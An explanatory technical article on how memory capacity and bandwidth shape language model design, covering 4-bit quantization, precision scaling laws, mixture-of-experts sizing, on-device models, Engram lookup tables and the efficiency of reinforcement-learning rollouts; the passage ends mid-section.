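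A model's number format can be changed after release. A third party converted K3's experts back to 4-bit integers to work with one existing route in SGLang, a program for serving models. The conversion's page, *Kimi-K3-W4AFP8*, lists K3's weights and shows that all 247,296 expert matrices were in 4 bits, while none of the other 2,398 sets of weights were.

The quality these models lost by using 4-bit weights is hard to measure, because a direct comparison would need a second copy trained without the rounding, which is very expensive at this size. Tests of post-training quantization give a rough estimate. Lee and colleagues rounded the experts of several finished models to NVFP4 and compared average scores on six tests. Qwen3.5-397B fell from 80.27 to 78.96, and one test of school mathematics accounted for about four fifths of the drop. Kimi K2.5 fell less, from 82.43 to 81.90, possibly because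 Moonshot had already trained it to work with 4-bit weights. Converting Kimi K2.6 from 4-bit integers to MXFP4, with activations also in 4 bits, lowered its score on the knowledge test MMLU from 89.62% to 89.05%. Both Kimi models were already in 4 bits before these tests, so the results are little help in estimating the loss from 16 bits to 4.

### Pretraining in 4 bits

NVIDIA went further and pretrained a model with 12 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens in NVFP4, a 4-bit format. It also trained a second copy in 8 bits. The 4-bit model's loss was less than 1% higher than the 8-bit model's for most of training and slightly over 1.5% higher at the end. The 4-bit model scored 62.58% on MMLU-Pro, and the 8-bit model scored 62.62%. The 4-bit model did about three points worse on coding, but NVIDIA suspects that this gap is noise. NVIDIA ran all these tests in 16 bits, so they measure the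 effect of training in 4 bits, not of serving the model in 4 bits.

Much of the model was never in 4 bits. NVIDIA kept 16% of the linear layers (the large weight matrices) in BF16, along with attention, and kept the master weights in 32 bits. With every linear layer in 4 bits, training diverged. The method also needed several techniques to control rounding errors:

- NVIDIA rounded gradients, the corrections that training applies to weights, at random. A value of 2.2 becomes 2 with 80% probability and 3 with 20%, so the errors cancel out on average.
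- It mixed the numbers in a block together before rounding some of the matrices, which spreads an outlier over the whole block. It mixed both inputs to a multiplication in matching ways, so that the effect cancels in the result.
- It gave each square of 16 × 16 weights one scale factor. Training uses each weight matrix in two orientations, and with square blocks the rounded weights are the same in both.

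Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, improved on this recipe but still had to keep the last 15% of the network in BF16. When they put every layer of an 8-billion-parameter model in 4 bits, training diverged after about 300 billion tokens. *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026) also found that removing the higher precision from the last four layers raised the loss gap from 0.59% to 0.91%, more than removing any other single technique did.

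The table collects the measured gaps in training or validation loss.

| Training method | Model and training length | Compared with | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit, DeepSeek | Two models smaller than V3, about 1 trillion tokens | BF16 | Under 0.25% |
| NVFP4, NVIDIA (2025) | 12 billion parameters, 10 trillion tokens | 8-bit | Slightly over 1.5% |
| MXFP4, NVIDIA (2025) | 8 billion parameters, 1 trillion tokens | BF16 | About 2.5% |
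| NVFP4, NVIDIA (2025) | 8 billion parameters, 1 trillion tokens | BF16 | About 1.5% |
| NVFP4, Agrusa and colleagues | 8 billion parameters, 1 trillion tokens | BF16 | Under 1.2% |
| NVFP4, Agrusa and colleagues | Mixture with 30 billion parameters, 1 trillion tokens | BF16 | Under 0.81% |

Closing a gap of 1% can take many more training tokens. In NVIDIA's comparison of the two formats, the MXFP4 model needed 36% more tokens to match the NVFP4 one. If closing the remaining 1.5% gap took 50% more tokens, 4-bit training could still take less time than BF16 training on a GB200, where FP4 arithmetic is four times as fast. But the 2025 report studies accuracy and does not measure the time saved, which would be smaller than the peak speeds suggest because much of the computation still uses higher precision.

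### What scaling laws predict

Kumar and colleagues looked for a general rule relating precision to loss. They trained 465 small models, most with between 30 and 220 million parameters, and found that using fewer bits had about the same effect as removing parameters. If only the weights are in low precision, their formula is

loss = A × N_eff^(−α) + B × D^(−β) + E

N_eff = N × (1 − e^(−P/γ))

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens and P is the number of bits per weight. N_eff is the effective number of parameters, and the other letters are fitted constants. If activations and the KV cache are also stored in low precision, each adds another factor of the same form that multiplies N. *1-Bit Wonder* (2026) keeps this general idea and includes the bits of the scale factors in P.

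If γ is 2.5, for example, an 8-bit model keeps 96% of its effective parameters and a 4-bit model keeps 80%. Seventy gigabytes can hold 70 billion weights at 8 bits, equivalent to 67 billion effective parameters, or 140 billion at 4 bits, equivalent to 112 billion. Counting only the memory used by weights, the formula gives more effective parameters at fewer bits for any fixed memory size and any value of γ. A developer short of memory is therefore better off building a larger model with fewer bits per weight. However, training twice as many parameters on the same text takes twice the arithmetic, and quantization-aware training does not reduce it.

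For developers limited by computing power, Kumar and colleagues instead found that 7 to 8 bits was best, whatever the amount of computation available. They assumed that weights, activations and attention all use the same precision, and that the computation needed for training is proportional to the number of parameters times the number of training tokens times the number of bits. Below 4 bits, a model would have to be more than four times as large to reach the same loss. *QuEST* (2025) used a better training method and found the best trade-off at about 4 bits, so the optimum depends on how well the method handles rounding.

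The most worrying prediction concerns models trained on very many tokens. For post-training quantization, Kumar and colleagues estimate the added loss as

added loss = C × (D^a ÷ N^b) × e^(−P/c)

where a and b are similar, so the damage grows roughly with the number of tokens per parameter. A possible reason is that longer training packs more information into each weight, and rounding then destroys more of it. Beyond some point, extra training makes the rounded model worse. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on about 2,000 tokens per parameter, far more than the 20 or so that make the best use of a training budget. *Scaling Laws for Floating Point Quantization Training* (2025) found that Kumar's formula fits floating-point training poorly, but also predicts a point beyond which more data does harm. Larger models, more bits and smaller blocks all push that point further away.

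NVIDIA's 12-billion-parameter model was trained on about 830 tokens per parameter, and its loss was still falling at the end. This does not contradict the prediction about post-training quantization, because NVIDIA rounded the numbers during training. In Kumar and colleagues' formula, post-training quantization adds no loss when a model trains and runs at the same precision, so the only remaining effect of low precision is a reduction in effective parameters. Quantization-aware training works for the same reason, and is most useful for models trained on a lot of text.

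The 4-bit results weaken the case for 7 to 8 bits as a general optimum. Kumar and colleagues fitted their formula to integers and put attention in low precision too, whereas NVIDIA used floating-point numbers in small blocks and kept the most sensitive layers in higher precision. Kumar and colleagues also tested only dense models, so it is unclear whether the formula should count total or active parameters in a mixture-of-experts model. V4-Pro trained on 33 trillion tokens, which is about 21 per total parameter but 670 per active parameter.

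NVIDIA's loss gap grew mostly in the last fifth of training, when weight updates were getting smaller. Switching to BF16 for that phase reduced the gap, so a developer could do most of a run in 4 bits and finish it in 16.

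## Do developers short of memory build smaller models?

Leading developers have mostly built bigger models, even though building a smaller one is the most obvious response to a shortage of memory. DeepSeek's largest model grew from 236 billion parameters in 2024 to 1.6 trillion in 2026, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion. The number of active parameters rose much more slowly. Developers do build small models for phones and laptops.

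### Totals grew and the active share fell

A developer short of memory capacity would want fewer total parameters, while one short of bandwidth would want fewer active parameters. The table covers models whose weights anyone can download. The figures for Grok-1 and DBRX come from Tramel's *Synthetic pretraining tracker* (2026), those for Qwen3 come from ByteByteGo's *How Open-Weight Models Changed the AI Landscape*, and those for LongCat, Inkling and Kimi K2 come from Raschka's *Percent Active Parameters per Token*.

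| Model | Year | Total parameters (billions) | Active parameters (billions) | Active share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-1 | 2024 | 314 | 79 | 25% |
| DBRX | 2024 | 132 | 36 | 27% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 2024 | 236 | 21 | 8.9% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | 405 | 405 | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 671 | 37 | 5.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 2025 | 235 | 22 | 9.4% |
| Kimi K2 | 2025 | 1,000 | 32 | 3.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 2025 | 21 | 3.6 | 17% |
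| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 1,600 | 49 | 3.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2026 | 284 | 13 | 4.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 2026 | 2,800 | 104 | 3.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 2026 | 552, plus 196 in lookup tables | 16 (8 in prefill) | 2.9% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 2026 | 1,000 | 49 | 4.9% |
| LongCat-2.5 | 2026 | 1,600 | 48 | 3.0% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 2026 | 594 | 17 | 2.9% |

From V2 to V4-Pro, DeepSeek multiplied total parameters by 6.8 but active parameters by only 2.3. Memory use grew less than total parameters because V4-Pro stores its experts in 4 bits. V4-Pro has 2.4 times as many parameters as V3 but takes up about 850 gigabytes, 27% more than V3 at 8 bits. DeepSeek used the memory it saved to build a larger model, when it could have made its flagship fit in less memory.

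Kimi K3 goes against the trend. Its active share is higher than K2's, but not because it uses many experts. According to *Kimi K3*, each token goes to 16 of 896 routed experts, or 1.8%. If nearly all the weights outside the active set belong to routed experts, the 16 chosen ones account for roughly 49 billion of the 104 billion active parameters, and the other 55 billion are in attention, shared experts and the rest of the model.

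Developers with very different chips have arrived at similar designs. Mistral trained Large 4 on 4,000 of NVIDIA's Grace Blackwell chips in its own European data centres (Franzen, 2026, *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*). The model has as many active parameters as V4-Pro. In China, Zhipu trained the 744-billion-parameter GLM-5 entirely on Huawei chips, according to AI Central's *What “Open-Weight AI” Means*.

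A model can have fewer parameters without losing quality if it improves in other ways. The base version of V4-Flash has less than half the total parameters of V3.2 and about a third of the active ones, yet *DeepSeek-V4* reports that it scores higher on most tests. Better training data is probably part of the reason.

*K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six models from a university institute in Abu Dhabi, offers a cleaner comparison. The institute trained a dense model with 32 billion parameters and a mixture with 36 billion, about 4 billion of them active, on identical data. The mixture came within a few points of the dense model, or matched it, on every test. For one user it reads about a seventh as many weights per token, but its files are slightly larger, at 75 gigabytes against 70. (The mixture also had two changes to attention that the dense model lacked, so sparsity alone may do a little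 worse.)

Developers of closed models rarely publish their sizes. In *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, Epoch AI used prices and output speeds to guess that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had around 400 billion parameters, and that leading models had shrunk by nearly a factor of ten since GPT-4. One reason, according to The Decoder's *Large language models aren't so large anymore, AI analysts estimate*, was that companies had learned to train smaller models on more text. Epoch AI expected sizes to grow again, and those of the open models have. The consultancy Omdia puts growth since 2021 at only about 5% a year, according to BizTechReports' *Frontier AI model growth slows as small models scale up* (2026). That is hard to reconcile with the table, but Omdia starts counting right after a hundredfold jump in size, and any such average depends on guesses about closed models.

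### Training a smaller model for longer

A developer who expects heavy use has a reason to keep the active part of a model small even if memory is plentiful. DeepMind's Chinchilla scaling laws, published in 2022, give the model size that reaches a certain loss with the least training, which works out at about 20 tokens per parameter. They leave out the cost of serving the model afterwards. Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, added it. With the operation counts used earlier, a dense model costs

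lifetime operations = 6 × N × D + 2 × N × S

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and S the number of tokens the model will process in service. The developer looks for the N and D that make this total as small as possible while keeping the loss the same. A larger S favours a smaller N.

A model with 35 billion parameters would need about 2.5 times as many training tokens to match a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. This estimate comes from the scaling laws, in which one part of the loss shrinks as parameters grow and another shrinks as training tokens grow. It assumes that the two parts are equal for the larger model, as they roughly are at the Chinchilla optimum, and that both follow a power law with an exponent of 0.35. Halving the parameters multiplies the first part by 2^0.35, or about 1.27. To keep the total loss the same,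 the second part must fall to about 0.73 of its old value, which takes the 2.5-fold increase in tokens.

| | 70 billion parameters | 35 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 1.4 trillion | 3.5 trillion |
| Operations for training | 5.9 × 10²³ | 7.4 × 10²³ |
| Lifetime total after serving 1 trillion tokens | 7.3 × 10²³ | 8.1 × 10²³ |
| Lifetime total after serving 10 trillion tokens | 19.9 × 10²³ | 14.4 × 10²³ |

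The smaller model costs 25% more to train but half as much to run, so it becomes cheaper overall after processing about 2.1 trillion tokens, or about a billion requests of 2,000 tokens each. Sardana and colleagues recommend training a smaller model for longer at roughly that level of demand.

Slow memory makes the smaller model break even sooner. In the formula, an operation costs the same in serving as in training. If it cost three times as much in serving, in line with Erdil's estimate for decode, the smaller model would break even after 0.7 trillion tokens. The smaller model would also leave 45 gigabytes of an H100 free for KV caches, compared with 10 for the larger one.

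Developers have trained models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. V4.1-Flash was trained on 45 trillion tokens, or about 2,800 for each parameter it uses in decode, and K2-Horizon's 7-billion-parameter model on about 3,200 per parameter. Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models and found that quality kept improving up to 10,000 tokens per parameter. They also found that scaling laws fitted only to ordinary token-to-parameter ratios overestimate the benefit of extra tokens at very high ratios, so the calculation above would be too optimistic if applied to a much smaller model.

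Two models with the same number of parameters can differ in speed if one has many narrow layers and the other has a few wide ones. *Scaling Inference-Efficient Language Models* (2025) therefore adds the model's shape to the Chinchilla scaling law. Fitted to six training runs, the extended law predicted loss to within 0.72%, while the original was off by 11.8% to 13.4%.

Shape matters for memory as well, because it determines the size of the KV cache. K2-Horizon's 7-billion-parameter model has 36 layers with 8 key-value heads of 128 numbers each. At two bytes per number, its cache takes

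2 × 36 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 147,456 bytes per token

Llama 3 70B has ten times as many parameters as the small model but a cache only 2.2 times as large. With 131,072 tokens of context, the small model's cache takes up 19 gigabytes, more than its 16-bit weights. Shrinking a model is therefore a poor way to save memory when long contexts use most of it.

### Phones and laptops

A phone or laptop usually serves one person, so it can't batch many users' requests to share each read of the weights, and its memory is far slower than HBM. The single module of ordinary server memory described earlier, at 51 gigabytes per second, gives an idea of how this limits speed. A dense model with 21 billion parameters, at 4.5 bits each including scale factors, takes up 11.8 gigabytes and could generate at most 4 tokens per second with that module. If the model used only 3 billion parameters per token, the limit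 would be about 30 tokens per second.

*SmallThinker* (2025) describes two models designed for local use with almost exactly this approach. One has 21 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, and the other has 4 billion, 0.6 billion of them active. With 4-bit weights, both generate more than 20 tokens per second on ordinary consumer processors. The larger model needs 8 gigabytes of memory and the smaller needs 1 gigabyte. In both cases this is less than the weights occupy, so some weights must remain in the device's storage until they are used. The models also mix two types of attention layer to shrink the KV cache.

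Google's Gemma 4 includes a similar model, with 26 billion parameters, of which 3.8 billion are active. A reader of Raschka's newsletter commented that people run it on laptops.

Phones have less memory, and the smallest K2-Horizon model is dense, with 0.9 billion parameters outside its vocabulary tables. Those tables hold two lists of numbers for every token in the vocabulary, one for input and one for output. The 250,624-token vocabulary of the institute's larger models would have added 770 million parameters to the small model, so the institute cut the vocabulary to 64,256 tokens and the tables to 197 million parameters. But the same text now takes more tokens, and each extra token needs another pass through the model.

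Speculative decoding suits a single user, but a separate draft model takes up memory that a phone can't easily spare. For its 0.9- and 7-billion-parameter models, the institute released small add-ons that let each model draft several tokens itself. According to *K2-Horizon*, the add-ons make decoding up to 2.2 times faster without changing the output.

Some methods shrink an existing model. *Pruning and Distilling Mixture-of-Experts into Dense Language Models* (2026) turns mixture-of-experts models into dense models with the same number of active parameters. Qwen3-30B shrinks from 30.5 billion parameters to 3.3 billion, and gpt-oss-20b from 20.9 billion to 3.6 billion. This cuts the memory needed to about a ninth and a sixth, respectively, but hardly changes how many weights the hardware reads per token when serving a single user.

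Meta's researchers took the opposite route and made a dense model skip most of its own weights. Lomeli, Groudiev and colleagues (2026), in *Model casting & Low-parameter gating*, start from the fact that the part of each layer that transforms tokens separately has three weight matrices. The output of the first acts as a gate on the second. Where the gate is exactly zero, the chip can skip the matching row of the second matrix and column of the third. They changed the gate function partway through training and added a penalty that pushed 90% of the gate values to zero. The first matrix still needs computing in full, so this reduces the arithmetic in that part of the layer by

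3 ÷ (3 − 2 × 0.9) = 2.5 times

On a processor without a graphics chip, a model with 5.8 billion parameters ran 1.53 times as fast from end to end. A version whose first matrix needs less computation ran 1.88 times as fast, but its loss was 0.93% higher than the dense original's. The method speeds up the model but doesn't reduce the memory it takes up. The tests processed one token at a time, whereas different tokens in a large batch would need different rows.

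These small models matter commercially. theCUBE Research found that, among models whose publishers declare a size, those under a billion parameters account for 83% of downloads and those above 100 billion for about 1%. However, downloads are a poor measure of use because one copy of a large model can serve millions of people.

### Moving parameters to cheaper memory

Developers who want a large model but lack HBM can keep some of its parameters in ordinary memory. Experts are awkward to move there because the router chooses them using numbers that the layer has only just computed. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem with Engram, a table of learned vectors that the model looks up by its most recent tokens. The addresses depend only on the text, so the software can fetch the vectors while the chip is still working on earlier layers.

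Engram first merges variants of a token, such as the same word with and without a capital letter. It then takes the last two tokens and the last three, and runs each sequence through eight hash functions, fixed formulas that turn a sequence into a row number. Unrelated sequences sometimes land on the same row, but they are unlikely to do so under all eight functions. Engram joins the vectors from these rows and computes a key k and a value v from them. The layer decides how much of the value to use by comparing the key with h, the list of numbers it currently holds for the token:

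gate = σ(h · k ÷ √d)

Here d is the length of the lists, and σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Engram normalizes the lists first. If the stored vector doesn't suit the context, the gate is close to zero. In Cheng and colleagues' examples, the gate opened at the end of fixed phrases such as "Alexander the Great".

When a fixed number of inactive parameters was divided between experts and lookup tables, giving 20% to 25% to the tables worked best at both model sizes tested. At about 10 billion total parameters, the loss fell from 1.7248 with only experts to 1.7109. Tables could take about 60% before the model became worse than the model with only experts.

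A larger test used models with 3.8 billion active parameters trained on 262 billion tokens. The first two models in the table have the same total size, and the third has a bigger lookup table.

| Test | Mixture, 26.7 billion parameters | With a 5.7-billion-parameter table, same total | With an 18.5-billion-parameter table, 39.5 billion total |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge) | 57.4 | 60.4 | 60.6 |
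| TriviaQA (facts) | 48.8 | 50.7 | 51.8 |
| BBH (reasoning) | 50.9 | 55.9 | 57.5 |
| MATH | 28.3 | 30.7 | 30.6 |
| HumanEval (coding) | 37.8 | 40.8 | 38.4 |

Surprisingly, the lookup table helped reasoning more than recall of facts. Cheng and colleagues argue that an ordinary model uses its first few layers to piece together names and stock phrases, and that the table frees those layers for other work. As evidence, they found that the activations at layer 5 of the Engram model most resembled those at about layer 12 of the ordinary mixture-of-experts model. The bigger table gave mixed results, possibly because the model needed more training to fill it.

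Other experiments removed or moved parts of Engram in a 3-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model. The model's loss was 1.808 without a table and 1.768 with tables totaling 1.6 billion parameters split between layers 2 and 6, though the improvement comes partly from the extra parameters. A single table worked best at layer 2, where the loss was 1.770, and the loss rose the deeper the table was placed. Removing the gate or the merging of token variants clearly raised the loss, while removing a small smoothing step after the lookup barely changed it.

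After the tables were switched off in a trained model, it kept 29% to 44% of its original scores on factual tests, but 81% to 93% on reading comprehension. The model had never trained without the tables, so the drop in factual scores probably exaggerates how much factual knowledge the tables hold.

To measure how much using ordinary memory slows a model, Cheng and colleagues stored an entire 100-billion-parameter table in a server's main memory and attached it to two small dense models running on an H800. Throughput fell by 1.9% for the 4-billion-parameter model and by 2.8% for the 8-billion-parameter model. They did not test a mixture-of-experts model, in which transfers from the table would have to share the system with traffic between experts.

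DeepSeek then built Engram into V4.1-Flash, with 196 billion parameters in two modules. That is about 27% of the model's inactive parameters, slightly more than the best share in the small experiments. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* also describes two changes. DeepSeek dropped the smoothing step and added lookups by the last four tokens, which had been slightly harmful with the much smaller tables. Each module makes 24 lookups per token (three sequence lengths and eight hash functions), and each lookup returns 256 one-byte numbers:

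2 × 24 × 256 = 12,288 bytes per token

At 10,000 tokens per second, that comes to 123 megabytes per second, a tiny fraction of what one module of ordinary memory can deliver. The tables would fill the memory of nearly two and a half H100s, and storing them in ordinary memory costs about a fifth as much.

DeepSeek changed the training data and most of the architecture when it added the tables, so it is unclear how much the tables improve V4.1-Flash. The saving in HBM applies only to serving. During training, DeepSeek splits the tables across the chips. It also keeps them in the chips' memory while the model generates answers for reinforcement learning, because the servers' main memory was running out.

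*DeepSeek-V4* describes a more limited use of the same idea. In the model's first few layers, a fixed hash of the token picks the experts instead of a learned router. As with Engram, the software can therefore determine in advance what it will need, and could in principle fetch those experts from ordinary memory. However, an expert is thousands of times larger than the few kilobytes that an Engram lookup needs.

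## Does memory bandwidth shape training too?

Memory bandwidth matters much less in pretraining, where a model learns from existing text, than in reinforcement learning, where the model must first generate the answers it learns from. Generating them is ordinary decoding and often takes most of the training time. Some methods that speed up decoding make training less stable, especially in mixture-of-experts models.

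### Pretraining

In pretraining the chips already have the whole text, so they process all its tokens at once, as in prefill. DeepSeek trained V4.1-Flash mostly on sequences of 65,536 tokens. Each token goes to 6 of 384 routed experts, so from a single sequence an expert receives on average

65,536 × 6 ÷ 384 = 1,024 tokens

At one byte per weight, that is 2,048 operations per byte read, over three times what an H100 needs to keep its arithmetic units busy. One training step covers about 1,500 such sequences. Arithmetic speed and the links between chips therefore usually limit pretraining, which is why DeepSeek restricted where V3's tokens could be sent.

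Memory capacity is a bigger concern, partly because of the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights. Adam, the common choice, stores two running averages for every weight, one of the gradient and one of its square. It moves the weight along the first average and uses the second to keep the step from being too large. At four bytes per number, these averages would take up 1,568 gigabytes for the 196 billion parameters in V4.1-Flash's Engram tables, compared with 196 gigabytes for the tables.

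DeepSeek used a method that stores only the first average, known as momentum. To control the size of the steps, the method arranges the proposed changes in a grid, with a row for each table entry and a column for each feature. It divides every row by its length, then every column by its length, and repeats this until all rows and columns are about equally large. Storing only one average halves the optimizer's data to 784 gigabytes, which saves the memory capacity of nearly ten H100s. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* reports that the method also trained the tables better than Adam did.

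The optimizer does little arithmetic per byte it moves, but it runs only once per training step. To update all 748 billion parameters, it would read the gradients, momentum and weights, then write back the new momentum and weights. This would move about 15 terabytes, which would take one H100 under five seconds. The matrix multiplications for the same step would take that chip about 80 minutes.

Training also has to keep activations in memory, because it computes gradients by going backward through the layers. V4.1-Flash carries four parallel lists of 5,120 numbers per token from layer to layer. At two bytes per number, storing them once per layer for one sequence would take 107 gigabytes, more than an H100 holds. DeepSeek splits long sequences over several chips. *DeepSeek-V4* describes how the company also discards some activations and recomputes them when needed, which saves memory but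 requires extra arithmetic.

Bandwidth does matter when mixing the four lists, because mixing involves very little arithmetic. DeepSeek's original software moved the equivalent of 20 lists per token for each mix. That takes an H100 about 61 nanoseconds, while the matrix multiplications in one layer take about 400. In V4.1-Flash, each block mixes the lists in proportions that the previous block calculated, so one pass over the data is enough, which halves the traffic. But DeepSeek wrote the faster program only for serving and kept the old one for pretraining, where the delay was evidently acceptable.

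### Why reinforcement learning is different

In reinforcement learning, the model generates answers, called rollouts, to a set of prompts. A program or another model scores them, and training makes the better answers more likely. In GRPO, a common method, the model generates several answers to each prompt, and an answer counts as good if it scores above the average for that prompt.

The share of time spent on rollouts depends heavily on their length. *History Rhymes* (2025) measured 84% for a coding model and 91% for a mathematics model when answers were limited to 16,000 tokens, and over 95% when the limit was 32,000 or more. *SortedRL* (2026) puts the share at up to 70% for 16,000 tokens. Iso, Mitra and colleagues at NVIDIA found 66% and 72% in two runs with 8-billion-parameter models (*Accelerating RL Post-Training Rollouts via System-Integrated Speculative Decoding*, 2026). The survey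 *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) notes a lower share for the shorter answers typical of commercial services.

A few very long answers cause much of the delay. In a test with Llama 3.1 8B, *EfficientRollout* (2026) found that 99% of the answers finished within 30 seconds, but the last one took about 123 seconds. For the remaining three quarters of the time, the chips were reading all the weights to finish fewer than 1% of the answers. This is close to the single-user case, where memory bandwidth limits speed most.

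*History Rhymes* and *SortedRL* both attribute slow rollouts to memory bandwidth. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) at Tencent report timings that help check this in *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?*. When they raised the number of answers per step from 256 to 1,024 on the same chips, the time to collect them rose only from 39 to 68 seconds. If the time consists of a fixed part and a part proportional to the number of answers, the fixed part is about 29 seconds, or three quarters of the original 39. Reading the weights contributes to the fixed part, but so does waiting for slow answers. In another run, doubling the batch roughly doubled the time to update the model, from 101 to 209 seconds, as one would expect if arithmetic is the limit.

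Increasing the batch size is therefore an easy remedy, up to a point. Li and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters until it reached a fixed score in mathematics, raising the learning rate with the square root of the batch size. Training took 11.9 hours with 128 prompts per step and 8.4 hours with 1,024. With 2,048 prompts, the model needed 60% more answers to reach the same score, and training took 14.7 hours.

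### Asynchronous rollouts

Asynchronous training avoids waiting for the slowest answers. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* describes a system that keeps a fixed number of answers in progress and starts a new prompt whenever enough answers have finished, regardless of which prompts they belong to. In earlier versions, adding whole batches at a time made the training measurements swing widely, and waiting for all the answers to one prompt delayed the system when some answers were long.

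Once enough answers are ready, DeepSeek interrupts the others, updates the model, and lets the new version continue them from the next token. Reusing the saved KV cache avoids another prefill, but the old version computed those keys and values, and the new version would have computed slightly different ones.

Short answers finish first and make up most of the early batches, so DeepSeek can discard some and limit how many answers each dataset has in progress. Long answers may contain tokens from several versions of the model. DeepSeek caps the proportion of old material and, when computing the update, ignores tokens that are too old.

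### Drafting several tokens at once

Speculative decoding can speed up rollouts as well as serving. With a small model as the drafter, the average time per token is

(drafting time + checking time) ÷ tokens produced per round

The main model accepts a drafted token with probability min(1, p/q), where p is the main model's probability for that token and q is the drafter's. After the first rejection, it discards the rest of the draft.

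DeepSeek-V3 and V4 include a small module for multi-token prediction, which DeepSeek used to draft one token per round. Drafts of three or five tokens reduced total output when the service was busy, because checking tokens that the model then rejects uses computing capacity that other users need. *DSpark* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes the replacement, which DeepSeek adopted two weeks after releasing the V4 preview.

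DSpark guesses five tokens in a single pass. Guesses made separately can clash, for example by joining the start of "New York" to the end of "Los Angeles", so a small extra component adjusts each guess to fit the one before it. Another component estimates how likely each token is to be accepted when checked, and a scheduler uses these estimates and the current load to decide how many tokens to check. In normal traffic, DeepSeek's service now checks four to six tokens per request in each pass, up from two. It checks fewer when it is busy.

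Drafting works better when the text is more predictable. On a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, the acceptance rate was 77% in mathematics, 68% in code and 46% in chat, and a round produced 5.6, 5.1 and 3.5 tokens respectively. In DeepSeek's live service, at the same total output, DSpark made V4-Flash 60–85% faster for each user than the one-token drafter did, and V4-Pro 57–78% faster. Cheng and colleagues note that limited room for KV caches often keeps batches too small to use all of the processor's arithmetic capacity. A shortage of either memory capacity or bandwidth can therefore be a reason to use speculative decoding.

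DeepSeek also uses DSpark for rollouts, but reinforcement learning makes drafting harder. *NgramRL* (2026) points out that a separate drafter competes for space in chip memory that training has already filled. The main model also changes at every step, so DeepSeek keeps training the drafter alongside it to keep the two similar. Iso and colleagues found that this continued training helped a drafter first trained on general chat, but made almost no difference for one first trained on suitable data.

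They tested drafts of different lengths in two runs, one starting from a base model and the other from a model that could already reason. The table shows the tokens per round and the generation speed relative to ordinary decoding.

| Drafted tokens | Base model: tokens per round | Base model: speed | Reasoning model: tokens per round | Reasoning model: speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.32 | 1.77× | 2.77 | 1.53× |
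| 5 | 4.35 | 1.44× | 3.23 | 0.84× |
| 7 | 5.06 | 1.21× | 3.48 | 0.71× |

If memory bandwidth alone had limited generation speed, checking more tokens would have added almost no time and longer drafts should have helped. Part of the slowdown may come from the drafter, which takes more time to produce a longer draft. But Iso and colleagues also tried a method that drafts without a model by looking for repeated phrases. It takes very little compute and produced over two tokens per round, yet generation took 1.4 times as long in one run and twice as long in the other. Checking must therefore have been slow, either because the batches already used much of the chips' arithmetic capacity or because the software handled the checks badly. Rollouts are not always limited by memory bandwidth, at least while the batch is full.

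With the best setting, a whole training step was only 1.41 times as fast in the first run and 1.35 times as fast in the second, because scoring and updating took as long as before. Accuracy changed in the same way with and without drafting. In an asynchronous version of the second run, where much of generation already overlapped with other work, the speedup was 1.24 times. NVIDIA projects a speedup of up to 2.5 times for a model with 235 billion parameters on 2,048 chips, but that figure comes from its own simulator.

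### Rollouts in fewer bits

A developer can also generate the answers with a quantized copy of the model. *FP8-RL* (2026) reports that generating answers in 8 bits was 10–20% faster than in 16 bits for dense models and 30–50% faster for mixtures of experts. Storing the KV cache in 8 bits helped further when memory was limited, because more answers fit in memory at once.

Unlike speculative decoding, quantization changes token probabilities. *AIS* (2026) explains that a quantized generator and a full-precision trainer give different probabilities even when they start from the same weights. The trainer then learns from answers that its own version of the model would have written slightly more or less often. This is called off-policy learning, and asynchronous rollouts also cause it.

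Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025) at Alibaba, in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, separate the two causes. The trainer multiplies each token's contribution by a ratio of probabilities, called an importance weight:

new model in trainer ÷ old model in generator = (old model in trainer ÷ old model in generator) × (new model in trainer ÷ old model in trainer)

The first factor on the right measures the mismatch between the two programs, and the second measures how much the model has changed since it wrote the answer. If the generator gave a token a probability of 0.50 and the trainer calculates 0.40 for the same model, the first factor is 0.8. The token is then given less weight because the generator writes it too often.

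In principle, an answer's weight should be the product of its tokens' ratios, but small errors then compound. If every ratio in a 10,000-token answer were 1.001, the product would be about 22,000. Developers therefore usually weight each token separately. Zheng and colleagues show that this is a good approximation only while the generator and the trainer remain similar. Many methods also use clipping, which ignores a token once its ratio has moved too far in the direction of the update.

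*FP8-RL* found that the correction was essential for matching the accuracy of 16-bit training, and that running both the generator and the trainer in 8 bits reduced the mismatch. Using 8 bits for both still caused problems in *Towards Full Pipeline FP8 Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026), where rounding noise pushed too many tokens outside the clipping limits and the model's output became much more random. Adjusting the limits to match a 16-bit run restored normal accuracy, and training was up to 1.5 times as fast as in 16 bits.

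### When the trainer picks different experts

Generators and trainers produce slightly different results even at the same precision, because they add numbers in different orders and each addition involves rounding. The effect is usually small in a dense model, but in a mixture of experts, a tiny difference can change which of two nearly tied experts the router picks, and the token then passes through different weights.

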